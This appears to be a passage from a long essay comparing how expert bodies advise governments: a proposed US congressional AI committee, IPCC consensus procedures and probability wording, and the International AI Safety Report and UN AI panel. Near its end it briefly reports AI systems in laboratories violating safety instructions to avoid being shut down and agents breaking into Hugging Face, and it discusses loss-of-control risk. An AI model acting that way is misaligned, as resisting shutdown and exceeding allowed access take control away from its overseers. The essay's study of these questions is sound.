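Several lawmakers have proposed concentrating AI expertise in a select committee, a panel that Congress sets up for one subject. Gallego called for one after Coxon's post, and Lieu pitched the idea privately to Democratic leaders. The lawmaker who thought Coxon was wrong also supported it, saying "it would be a waste" for staff to learn so much about AI when the panel could do it for them. Others disliked the threat to their own committees' jurisdiction. Jeffries was undecided in September.

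The Democrats then won both chambers in November and nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. Congress does not appear to have formed an AI select committee since. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, still proposes one, with members from both chambers, to deal with the danger of automated AI research. The newly elected Congress could not create it before convening on 3 January 2027 in any case.

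The committee's members would have time to learn the subject and to call the same witnesses back, so they could question them in autumn about forecasts made in spring. But the chair would pick the witnesses. The committee could repeat the pattern of 2023, though with better-informed members, unless the resolution creating it requires either that rival experts appear together or that the committee explain its reasons in a report.

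The incoming majority has been planning investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers have promised, and its entries for 22 and 23 November cover Nvidia, export controls and Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's chief executive. Members want Huang to testify under oath about where his chips went and who in the government helped him get his job back.

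## Consensus reports in climate science

A congressional committee hears a few witnesses and need not record how it judged their testimony. Since 1988, climate scientists have advised governments through a more elaborate process, run by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are 195 governments. The scientists write consensus reports, which describe the state of the evidence in a text their authors must agree on. They are volunteers who assess published work and do no new research for the panel. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects on people and nature, and Working Group III the ways of limiting climate change. The UN modelled its AI panel partly on this design.

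### From the outline to the approved summary

An assessment begins with a list of chapter headings, which experts draft at a scoping meeting and governments then approve. This approval is more than a formality. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

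Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, selects among them. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), each team should reflect the range of scientific views, include people from developing countries, mix newcomers with veterans and balance men and women. The bureau has to report how far it met these aims, whereas committee chairs in Congress do not have to report on the balance of their witness lists.

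The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed studies, and experts normally get eight weeks to comment. The IPCC (2024) calls this review "essentially open to all", because reviewers declare their own expertise. Experts and governments then review a revised draft. The authors answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Drafts of the 2007 report drew 90,000 comments, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, an international body of science academies. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the criticism, but the authors have the final say.

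Under IPCC rules, authors should point out competing views that have "significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. The authors decide which views have that much support. A government can have its objection to a finding put on record, but the rules don't give a dissenting author that right. IPCC chapters therefore describe a good deal of disagreement but almost never record a dissent with the dissenter's name and reasons.

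Governments accept the IPCC's long chapters without going through the text. They approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus, in a session that the chapter authors attend, as Ouranos' *Understanding the IPCC* (2026) explains. The authors can reject any change that contradicts their chapters. These sessions last for days and often end with an all-night meeting, so the InterAcademy Council's reviewers worried that stamina and large delegations carried too much weight. Some scientists also suspected political motives behind late rewording. The benefit that offsets these risks is a text that every member government has agreed to. A minister will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that the government's own delegates approved.

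### Words tied to probabilities

The IPCC tries to keep the meaning of "likely" consistent across chapters by using calibrated language, a set of fixed terms tied to stated levels of confidence or ranges of probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version in use since the 2013 report.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this, but confidence should increase with evidence and agreement. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level. The claim that AI will escape human control within a decade would probably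 receive these two ratings.

If authors can put a probability on an outcome, they may use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
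| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, and likelihood describes how probable the outcome is. The InterAcademy Council gives the example of rolling two dice, where we can have very high confidence that a double six is extremely unlikely. Its reviewers questioned the need to state both. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly agreed, and let authors leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high.

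The 2007 report concluded, for example, that losses from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets had "very likely" contributed to sea-level rise between 1993 and 2003. Satellites and aircraft had measured the ice in several ways, but only over a short period, and the results were much better for Greenland than for Antarctica. A team using the later guidance might call that medium evidence with high agreement and assign the finding high confidence.

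The assessment estimated that Greenland added 0.21 millimetres a year to sea level, give or take 0.07, and that Antarctica added 0.21, give or take 0.35, with margins meant to cover 90% of the probability. If the errors are independent, the total is 0.42, give or take 0.36. On a bell curve, a 90% margin is 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.22, and zero lies about 1.9 standard deviations below the estimate. The chance that the ice sheets together raised sea level is then about 97%, which would have justified "extremely likely". The assessment used the weaker term, perhaps because nobody knew whether the errors followed a bell curve.

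Readers don't interpret probability terms as the authors mean them. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Their answers tended towards the middle of the scale. Many put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, even with the official key in front of them. A later study in 24 countries found much the same, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag had shown in 2003 that the stakes matter too, because people chose stronger probability words for a hurricane than for equally likely snow flurries. An official who reads that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" may therefore infer a different probability from the one the authors meant.

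### Sea level and the missing ice

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or longer. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that it would stay stable through this century. While the next report was being written, observers found parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than models had simulated. Glaciers were speeding up as they flowed into the ocean, and no model could predict how much they would accelerate.

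*Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes four options the authors had. They could use the models anyway and attach warnings, estimate the ice loss by several simpler methods and print all the results, or present their range as a probable lower bound. The fourth option, which they chose, was to calculate what they understood, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assume that the recent extra flow of ice would continue at the same rate.

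The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. It added in the chapter that if ice flow sped up in step with global temperature, the top of the range would increase by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres, reaching 0.76 metres in the highest scenario. The IPCC stressed that it could not assess how likely this was, and warned in the summary that "larger values cannot be excluded". GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* reproduces this caveat beside its chart.

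An attentive reader could find all of this, but the table in the summary stopped at 0.59, whereas the top of the range in 2001 had been 0.88. The difference came largely from a change in how uncertainty was handled, but a coastal planner who compared the two headline figures would have thought the danger had shrunk, just when glaciologists were becoming more worried.

In *Science* that September, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes at the expense of extreme possibilities, and that the numbers for expected outcomes then stuck in policymakers' minds. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and several colleagues rejected this as misleading in a letter that *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises, and pointed to the warnings in the report's text. Oppenheimer,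 O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that a qualification in the prose does not make up for numbers in a prominent table. Budescu's results support Oppenheimer on this point, since people who misread a term with its definition in front of them are unlikely to adjust their reading of a table because of a sentence printed elsewhere.

It is less clear that the search for consensus caused the omission. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the people involved, none of whom mentioned pressure to agree. New data had unsettled the field, and new writing teams were working with a new chapter structure. Working Group II published a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in it. The IPCC's rules evidently allowed this, but the Working Group I authors decided against it.

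The IPCC's 2013 report added an estimate for rapid ice flow, and the top of its range for high emissions reached 0.98 metres by 2100. It also rated a range that covered 90% of the model results as only "likely", or at least 66% probable, to allow for whatever the models lacked. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, describes how the 2021 report then separated the two kinds of uncertainty. For processes that could be modelled, the report gave likely ranges that run from 0.28 metres with very low emissions to 1.01 metres with very high ones. It also included a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which ice shelves break up early. According to the Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise*, this could add about another metre by 2100. The 2021 report assigned low confidence to the storyline's numbers, some of which came from expert elicitation, and gave the storyline no precise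 probability.

The US government's coastal scenarios now range from 0.3 to 2.0 metres of sea level rise by 2100, and *Sea Level Projections From the IPCC 6th Assessment Report* traces that range to the 2021 assessment, including its low-confidence projections. In a separate study with practitioners, van de Wal et al. (2022) estimated a high-end rise of up to 1.6 metres under high emissions. The designer of a nuclear power station probably can't ignore such figures, though someone building a garden wall near the beach can.

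Authors who can't agree on a number can still agree that a terrible outcome is possible, roughly how bad it would be, and that nobody knows how probable it is. The 2007 report left rapid ice flow out of its main range partly because researchers disagreed about it. The 2021 report presented that disagreement as a finding. Policymakers waited 14 years for this change, which is a long delay when they have to plan sea walls far in advance.

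### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The mistake that did the most damage to the IPCC's public reputation was much less consequential. In a chapter of the 2007 report, Working Group II stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if the warming continued. The chapter cited a report by the environmental group WWF that had not been peer reviewed. The error became a scandal in early 2010, shortly after someone leaked climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia. In March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures, and a committee of 12 experts reported in August.

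The committee could reconstruct the failure because the IPCC had kept every comment and answer. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that one sentence said the glaciers would disappear and the next said they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres. Another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors noted that they had been unable to get hold of her references, and left the claim in. India's government called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it referenced or deleted in the policymakers' summary, which in the end did not include the 2035 date. Outsiders had found the problem in time, but the review editors hadn't made the authors address it.

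The committee was at least as critical of how Working Group II used calibrated language. The group had assigned "high confidence", which then meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, to the statement that in some African countries harvests from rain-fed farming "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". Only a few unpublished studies supported the statement, and "up to" makes it nearly impossible to refute, so ministers could learn little from it, however high the stated confidence. The committee wanted probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence.

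Many of its proposals were adopted. In November 2011 the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures, and the current rules provide for a final round of written government comments before the approval session, publication of drafts and answers, and a protocol for investigating errors. The panel also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers from the confidence scale and asked authors for a "traceable account" of how they reached each key finding. They also suggested that authors write down their own estimates before any group discussion, since groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it.

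The IPCC did not go as far as the committee wanted on independence. The committee had recommended an executive committee with three independent members, but the IPCC set one up with only its own officers. The committee also said that review would be truly independent only if someone outside the writing process chose the review editors, but the bureau still chooses them. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined Working Group II's report in detail and found that the errors did not affect the report's main conclusions.

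### Too cautious, or closed to dissent?

Critics accuse the IPCC of two nearly opposite faults. Brysse and colleagues describe one of these. They think IPCC authors lean towards "erring on the side of least drama", because scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones and fear being accused of crying wolf. They give the example of NASA scientists who warned in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the scientists of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman said afterwards that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

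Critics on the other side complain that a consensus process shuts people out. *Scientific consensus-seeking*, another scholarly chapter on the IPCC, cites philosophers who argue that the process masks legitimate disagreement. John Christy, a climatologist who doubts the larger projections of warming, told the InterAcademy Council's committee that lead authors don't always cite views they disagree with. In response, the committee recommended that authors document the range of views they had considered. In 2025, Christy helped write a rival assessment for the US Energy Department.

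Both charges can be checked against the IPCC's past projections, which should have overestimated warming if the panel habitually suppressed good sceptical arguments, and underestimated it if the panel avoids drama.

They have done neither to any great extent on temperature. Brysse and colleagues draw on a 2008 comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the first IPCC report, from 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, while the next three taken together were in line with observations. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found in 2007 that the 0.33°C of warming since 1990 lay in the upper part of the range projected in 2001. The most thorough test came in 2020, when Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC reports. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, rising to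 14 once the researchers corrected for emissions and other influences the modellers could not have known in advance.

Sea level, by contrast, has risen faster than the earlier reports projected. Rahmstorf's team found that the 2001 report had implied a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. The 2007 report's central estimate for the 2090s, in a middling scenario, was 3.8 millimetres a year. The rate in recent years has been about 4.7, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal. Natural variation can shift any one decade's rate by about a millimetre, but even with that allowance, the sea is rising at roughly the rate projected for the 2090s, some seventy years early. The 2013 projections have been much more accurate. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* found them "highly consistent" with observations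 so far.

The record therefore supports the charge of excessive caution for sea level, but hardly at all for average temperature. Brysse and colleagues claim a more general bias based on a few cases that partly overlap, since melting ice is one reason the sea rose faster than expected. Oppenheimer co-wrote their paper, so it isn't independent support for his 2007 complaint.

The charge that the IPCC excluded dissenters is stronger as a complaint about the text than as a claim that it ignored sceptics who were right about temperature. A reader of the 2007 summary could not have told which glaciologists expected much more ice loss, or why. The two sets of critics want nearly the same remedy for this. Curry (2012), a critic of the IPCC, called in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* for the full range of plausible scenarios, with a rough judgement of how likely each is. Oppenheimer and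 his co-authors had likewise suggested that the 2007 authors could have published the range and highlighted their disagreement.

### Why the method suited the climate

The IPCC did best on global temperature, where its authors already agreed on a great deal. Physicists have understood since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. Most scientific critics of the IPCC, including Curry and Christy, accept this and argue about how much warming follows. An author team can work on a disagreement like that because everyone can say what measurement would change their mind.

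Thermometer records cover much of the globe from the second half of the nineteenth century, and continuous measurements of carbon dioxide began in 1958. Authors could therefore test a model against decades of data before relying on it, and later researchers could check their work.

Neither advantage applied to fast-flowing ice in 2007, when glaciologists had no accepted theory of how quickly an ice shelf breaks up and only short satellite records. The IPCC had the same rules and many of the same people, but it produced a range that misled its readers. This is probably the best evidence that its success with temperature owed as much to the state of the science as to its procedure.

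The climate also changes slowly enough for a report to remain useful for years, which matters because the sixth assessment took from 2015 to 2023. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that in late 2025 the governments again failed to agree on a timeline for the seventh. Many wanted the main reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to read them before approval. A panel that had started work on AI in early 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 was new, would be finishing about now if it had taken as long as the sixth assessment.

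## Consensus reports on AI

Governments have since commissioned two consensus reports on AI, both on a much faster schedule than the IPCC's. The International AI Safety Report began with the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The other report comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

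Like the IPCC, both groups summarise existing research and do none of their own. But neither follows the IPCC in asking governments to approve a summary line by line. This saves time, though it also means that no government has committed itself to any of the text.

### Who writes, and who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two versions of the International AI Safety Report. The UN and the countries that attended the Bletchley summit each nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts but does not write them. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has "final decision-making authority" over the scope and wording, including when the panel can't agree.

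The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar arrangement. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined version. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes its authors' response to every comment, but the 2024 rules don't require this, so outsiders may never learn which objections the team rejected.

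The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics who expect institutions to keep AI in check. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic of the technology itself, and Michael I. Jordan are not listed as contributors to any of the three versions, though the lists don't show whether anyone asked them.

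Bengio (2024) kept companies out of the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence because they do so much of the research. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), credits Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its reviewers.

The UN panel has no equivalent of Bengio's final say. According to the UN, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then proposed a list of 40, whom the General Assembly appointed for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, no more than two may share a nationality, and the UN does not review or approve their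 findings. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". The UN's own summary of the mandate mentions evidence-based assessments but not disagreement. Under the UK government's rules for the safety report, reports should likewise acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community".

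The UN panel started without a procedure for recording its members' disagreements. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states settles such rules, but the UN panel has to write its own. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the UK's delegate urged them to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish what they decided. Their report appeared four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden complain that they found no such procedure in the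 report.

### One named dissenter

The UK's rules for the safety report provide for recorded dissent, meaning a disagreement published with the dissenter's name and reasons. Advisory panel members see a near-final draft, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The interim version has such an appendix, which only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland used. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take the findings less seriously. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, public information and democracy, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

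Seoighe's points are reasonable, but they concern tone and coverage, and he did not dispute any claim about what AI can or will be able to do. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section of differing views, although the original rules also allowed such views to be recorded in a footnote. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they did not say there who disagreed with whom, so a minister learns only that the experts are not unanimous.

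The rules probably explain much of the silence. Members nominated by governments, several of whom work in ministries, have the right to a published dissent, but senior advisers and writers don't. In 2025, an official from the United Arab Emirates prime minister's office could have put an objection on record, but Hinton and Narayanan, who publicly disagree about how dangerous AI is, could not. The IPCC's rules have the same gap.

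The UN panel names no dissenters. Its disclaimer states that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the earlier UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, uses the same word in a nearly identical disclaimer. That body called its agreement a "majority consensus", which at least suggested that some members had been in a minority.

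Without a disclaimer like this, a single objector could have held up the report, since forty people from different disciplines could hardly have agreed on every sentence of a long text in three months. But the disclaimer also spares members from saying which points they reject. The published text would be the same whether one member or fifteen disagreed with the passage on loss of control.

### How the reports word three disputes

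Both bodies can still report disagreement among researchers generally, whether or not their own members dissent by name. How well they do this varies greatly by subject.

#### The pace of progress

In the 2024 interim version, Bengio's team reported that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The team left this division out of the 2026 executive summary, writing instead that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". No outcome could prove that range of possibilities wrong. The team explained that constraints such as a shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and that AI might accelerate it by speeding up AI research. They also added more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research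 Institute, and some of these can be checked later.

The UN panel took firmer positions. It wrote that the improvement in capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", and listed "exponential acceleration of the technology" among long-term developments without giving a date or probability. In the same chapter, it described the field as moving from passive prediction to "world models". LeCun has argued for years that AI needs this shift, but many researchers at the leading companies doubt that it does. The panel thus took one expectation from each camp and reported both as trends, without indicating that anyone disputes them.

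#### Loss of control

The most useful part of the interim version explained why experts had no consensus on how likely loss of control was or when it might happen. It said that differing views "often stem from differing expectations about the steps society will take", about how well those steps will work, and about how fast capabilities will advance. A legislator could ask a witness about each of these expectations.

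According to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, some experts considered loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

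Five months later, the UN panel wrote that as systems gain agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this. It mentioned no opposing view in that passage. Part of the difference is that the 2026 safety report reserves "loss of control" for situations with no clear path to regaining it, while losing control of "one or more AI agents" could also mean that a single program deletes the wrong files before somebody switches it off. LeCun could accept the panel's statement with that kind of failure in mind, and Hinton could accept it while thinking of the end of humanity. Such broad wording makes consensus easier to reach, but it hides the disagreement that a government most needs to understand.

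#### Jobs

Bengio and colleagues reported that economists disagree about the size of AI's effects on jobs. Some expect new work to make up for the jobs lost, while others think widespread automation could substantially cut employment and wages.

The UN panel did much better on this subject than on the other two. It cited both a study of American workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It also gave a cautious forecast, in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and an extreme one, in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply because machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The panel stated that research "does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects".

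Researchers asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters what would follow from several scenarios for AI progress. The experts' predictions varied far more within each scenario than between scenarios. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how capable it would become.

The panel could have treated loss of control the same way, by presenting the strongest evidence on each side and the assumption that separates them. Its task was easier for employment, though, because economists publish forecasts in common units and have decades of data, while no comparable record exists for loss of control.

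The jobs chapter also shows signs of haste. In the main text, the panel describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity growth by 2030, but in a footnote it describes the same figure as total productivity growth from all sources. The two readings imply very different effects of AI. An outside economist would probably have caught this, but the panel left its wider consultation with external experts for later.

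### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio warns publicly about loss of control and wants governments to license frontier AI, so sceptics have a reason to distrust reports that he leads. This objection is stronger against the International AI Safety Report, where he picks the writers and settles the wording, than against the UN panel, where he is one of two co-chairs among 40 members.

The wording gives the objection little support. The 2026 edition states that progress may plateau and that current systems can't yet escape control, which a chair bent on spreading alarm would be unlikely to allow. Narayanan has also remained a senior adviser through all three versions. He might have left if he thought the text was propaganda, though advisers can stay despite considerable disagreement.

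Bias in the choice of topics would be harder to detect. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they consulted widely and wanted to complement the UN panel, which covers the broader subjects. That division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the project with the subjects that most worry its chair.

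Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the UN report. They say it emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophe, which mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't question anyone's integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. That explanation would be useful, but the complaint seems overstated, since the panel's seven chapters of findings include one on security and others on science and health, the economy, human rights, and culture and children.

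The co-chairs' public statements are more open to criticism. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In the press release (UN, 2026), Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", a much larger claim. Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and "to our species" were "too high". The executive summary mentions possible catastrophic outcomes but does not include her judgement about the species. Newspapers quote co-chairs far more readily than executive summaries, so many officials will have seen the panel's findings in this stronger form.

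The two projects share several people besides Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the safety report. Two other UN panel members, Hoda Heidari and Balaraman Ravindran, worked on earlier editions of the safety report, Heidari as a writer and Ravindran as India's nominee. Amandeep Singh Gill coordinates the UN panel's secretariat and was the UN's nominee to Bengio's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the 2026 safety report repeatedly, including for the point that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. Because of this overlap, a minister should count agreement between the two reports as rather less than two independent opinions, just as three worried colleagues at Anthropic should count as fewer than three independent opinions.

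Other members have interests too. Oweke counted four of the 40 whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report, and its list of members gives each person's country but not their employer. The panel named its donors but not the amounts they gave. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth.

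### Findings that age within months

Bengio's team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far ahead of any earlier model's in programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front. To his credit, he admitted that on one test o3 had achieved something that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". His admission is a reason for caution about experts' short-term expectations. He also reminded readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

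Any annual report has this problem. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over twelve months, the length would grow by a factor of between 3.3 (2^(12/7)) and 8 (2^(12/4)), so a figure that was exactly right on publication day would be too low by that factor when the next edition appeared. The safety report's own numbers fit this. In February 2026 it stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

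Both bodies have tried to close the gap with shorter publications. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued a "key update" on capabilities for *International AI Safety Report 2025* that October, between the two full editions. The UN panel may publish thematic briefs, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. Events can still move faster than these publications. On 1 July 2026 the panel warned that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

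A benchmark score may be out of date within months, but the interim version's account of why experts disagree about loss of control is still a good guide two and a half years later. A report would stay useful longer if it explained more of the arguments and included fewer scores.

### The American vote

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

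Euronews (2026) reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel has no power to dictate anything, so this criticism does not apply to it. The panel had also not yet produced any scientific work for her to dispute. The Assembly had created it by consensus six months earlier, and two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on it.

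Ukraine abstained for a more specific reason. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Ukraine's delegate said the Russian nominee might have a conflict of interest because of links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Published declarations of interest from the members, if any existed, would have helped others judge whether there was a conflict.

The vote still matters, because American companies build many of the systems the panel has to assess. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The panel also says that government experts mostly see the test results developers choose to share. Without the US government's support, the panel will probably find it harder to get other results. American officials can also set the panel's findings aside without contradicting anything their government has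 approved.

The United States may be distancing itself from the safety report as well. A Commerce Department official represented the United States on the advisory panels for the interim version and the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists more than two dozen countries with nominees, but not the United States.

### Assessments without recommendations

Neither body is supposed to recommend policy. This can frustrate a legislator who has read a long report on the risks and still has to decide whether to vote for licensing. But a report that recommended licensing would have lost the support of many of the governments that nominate its advisers, and perhaps that of Narayanan, who opposes restricting who may develop AI. The rule also makes Bengio's position as chair easier to defend, because it keeps his preferred policy out of the text.

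The safety report has strict rules against making policy recommendations. The UN panel, which calls itself "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", has been looser. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively a recommendation. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, so a UN body was suggesting a larger role for the UN. Both ideas may be good, but a sceptical government could fairly ask where the panel's scientific findings end and its policy advice begins.

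At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the panel, which had only described the evidence dilemma. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*. A politician may choose to favor acting early, but that was his own position, not a finding of the panel.

### What governments have done with the reports

Governments have given both reports plenty of attention, though this does not show that the reports changed anyone's decisions. Bengio's team presented the interim version at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the next two editions appeared shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Ministers wrote admiring forewords. The General Assembly held a briefing on the UN panel on 19 June 2026, transcribed in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Governments then discussed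 AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the panel's report on the agenda.

The influence of such reports is easier to trace in California. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published a report on frontier AI policy that drew on the January 2025 safety report. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, had also helped write the safety report. Unlike the safety report, the California report made recommendations, chiefly for more transparency and incident reporting. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's opening findings refer to the group's work.

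So California's legislature acted on advice that rested partly on the international assessment. It is hard to say how much the assessment contributed, because legislators there had been arguing about frontier AI since early 2024 and the advisory group used many other sources. The international assessment only summarised the evidence. The advisory group, which was smaller and worked for one government, turned it into proposals that a legislature could vote on.

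## Emergency scientific advice in the Covid-19 pandemic

Bengio's team and the UN panel had months to write their reports, and IPCC authors have years, but ministers in an emergency may need an answer within days. The British government then turns to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times about Covid-19 between January 2020 and February 2022. A public inquiry has since questioned many of the people who gave or received SAGE's advice, and has published their notes and emails. These show in unusual detail how SAGE dealt with disagreement.

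### From a minister's question to a single minute

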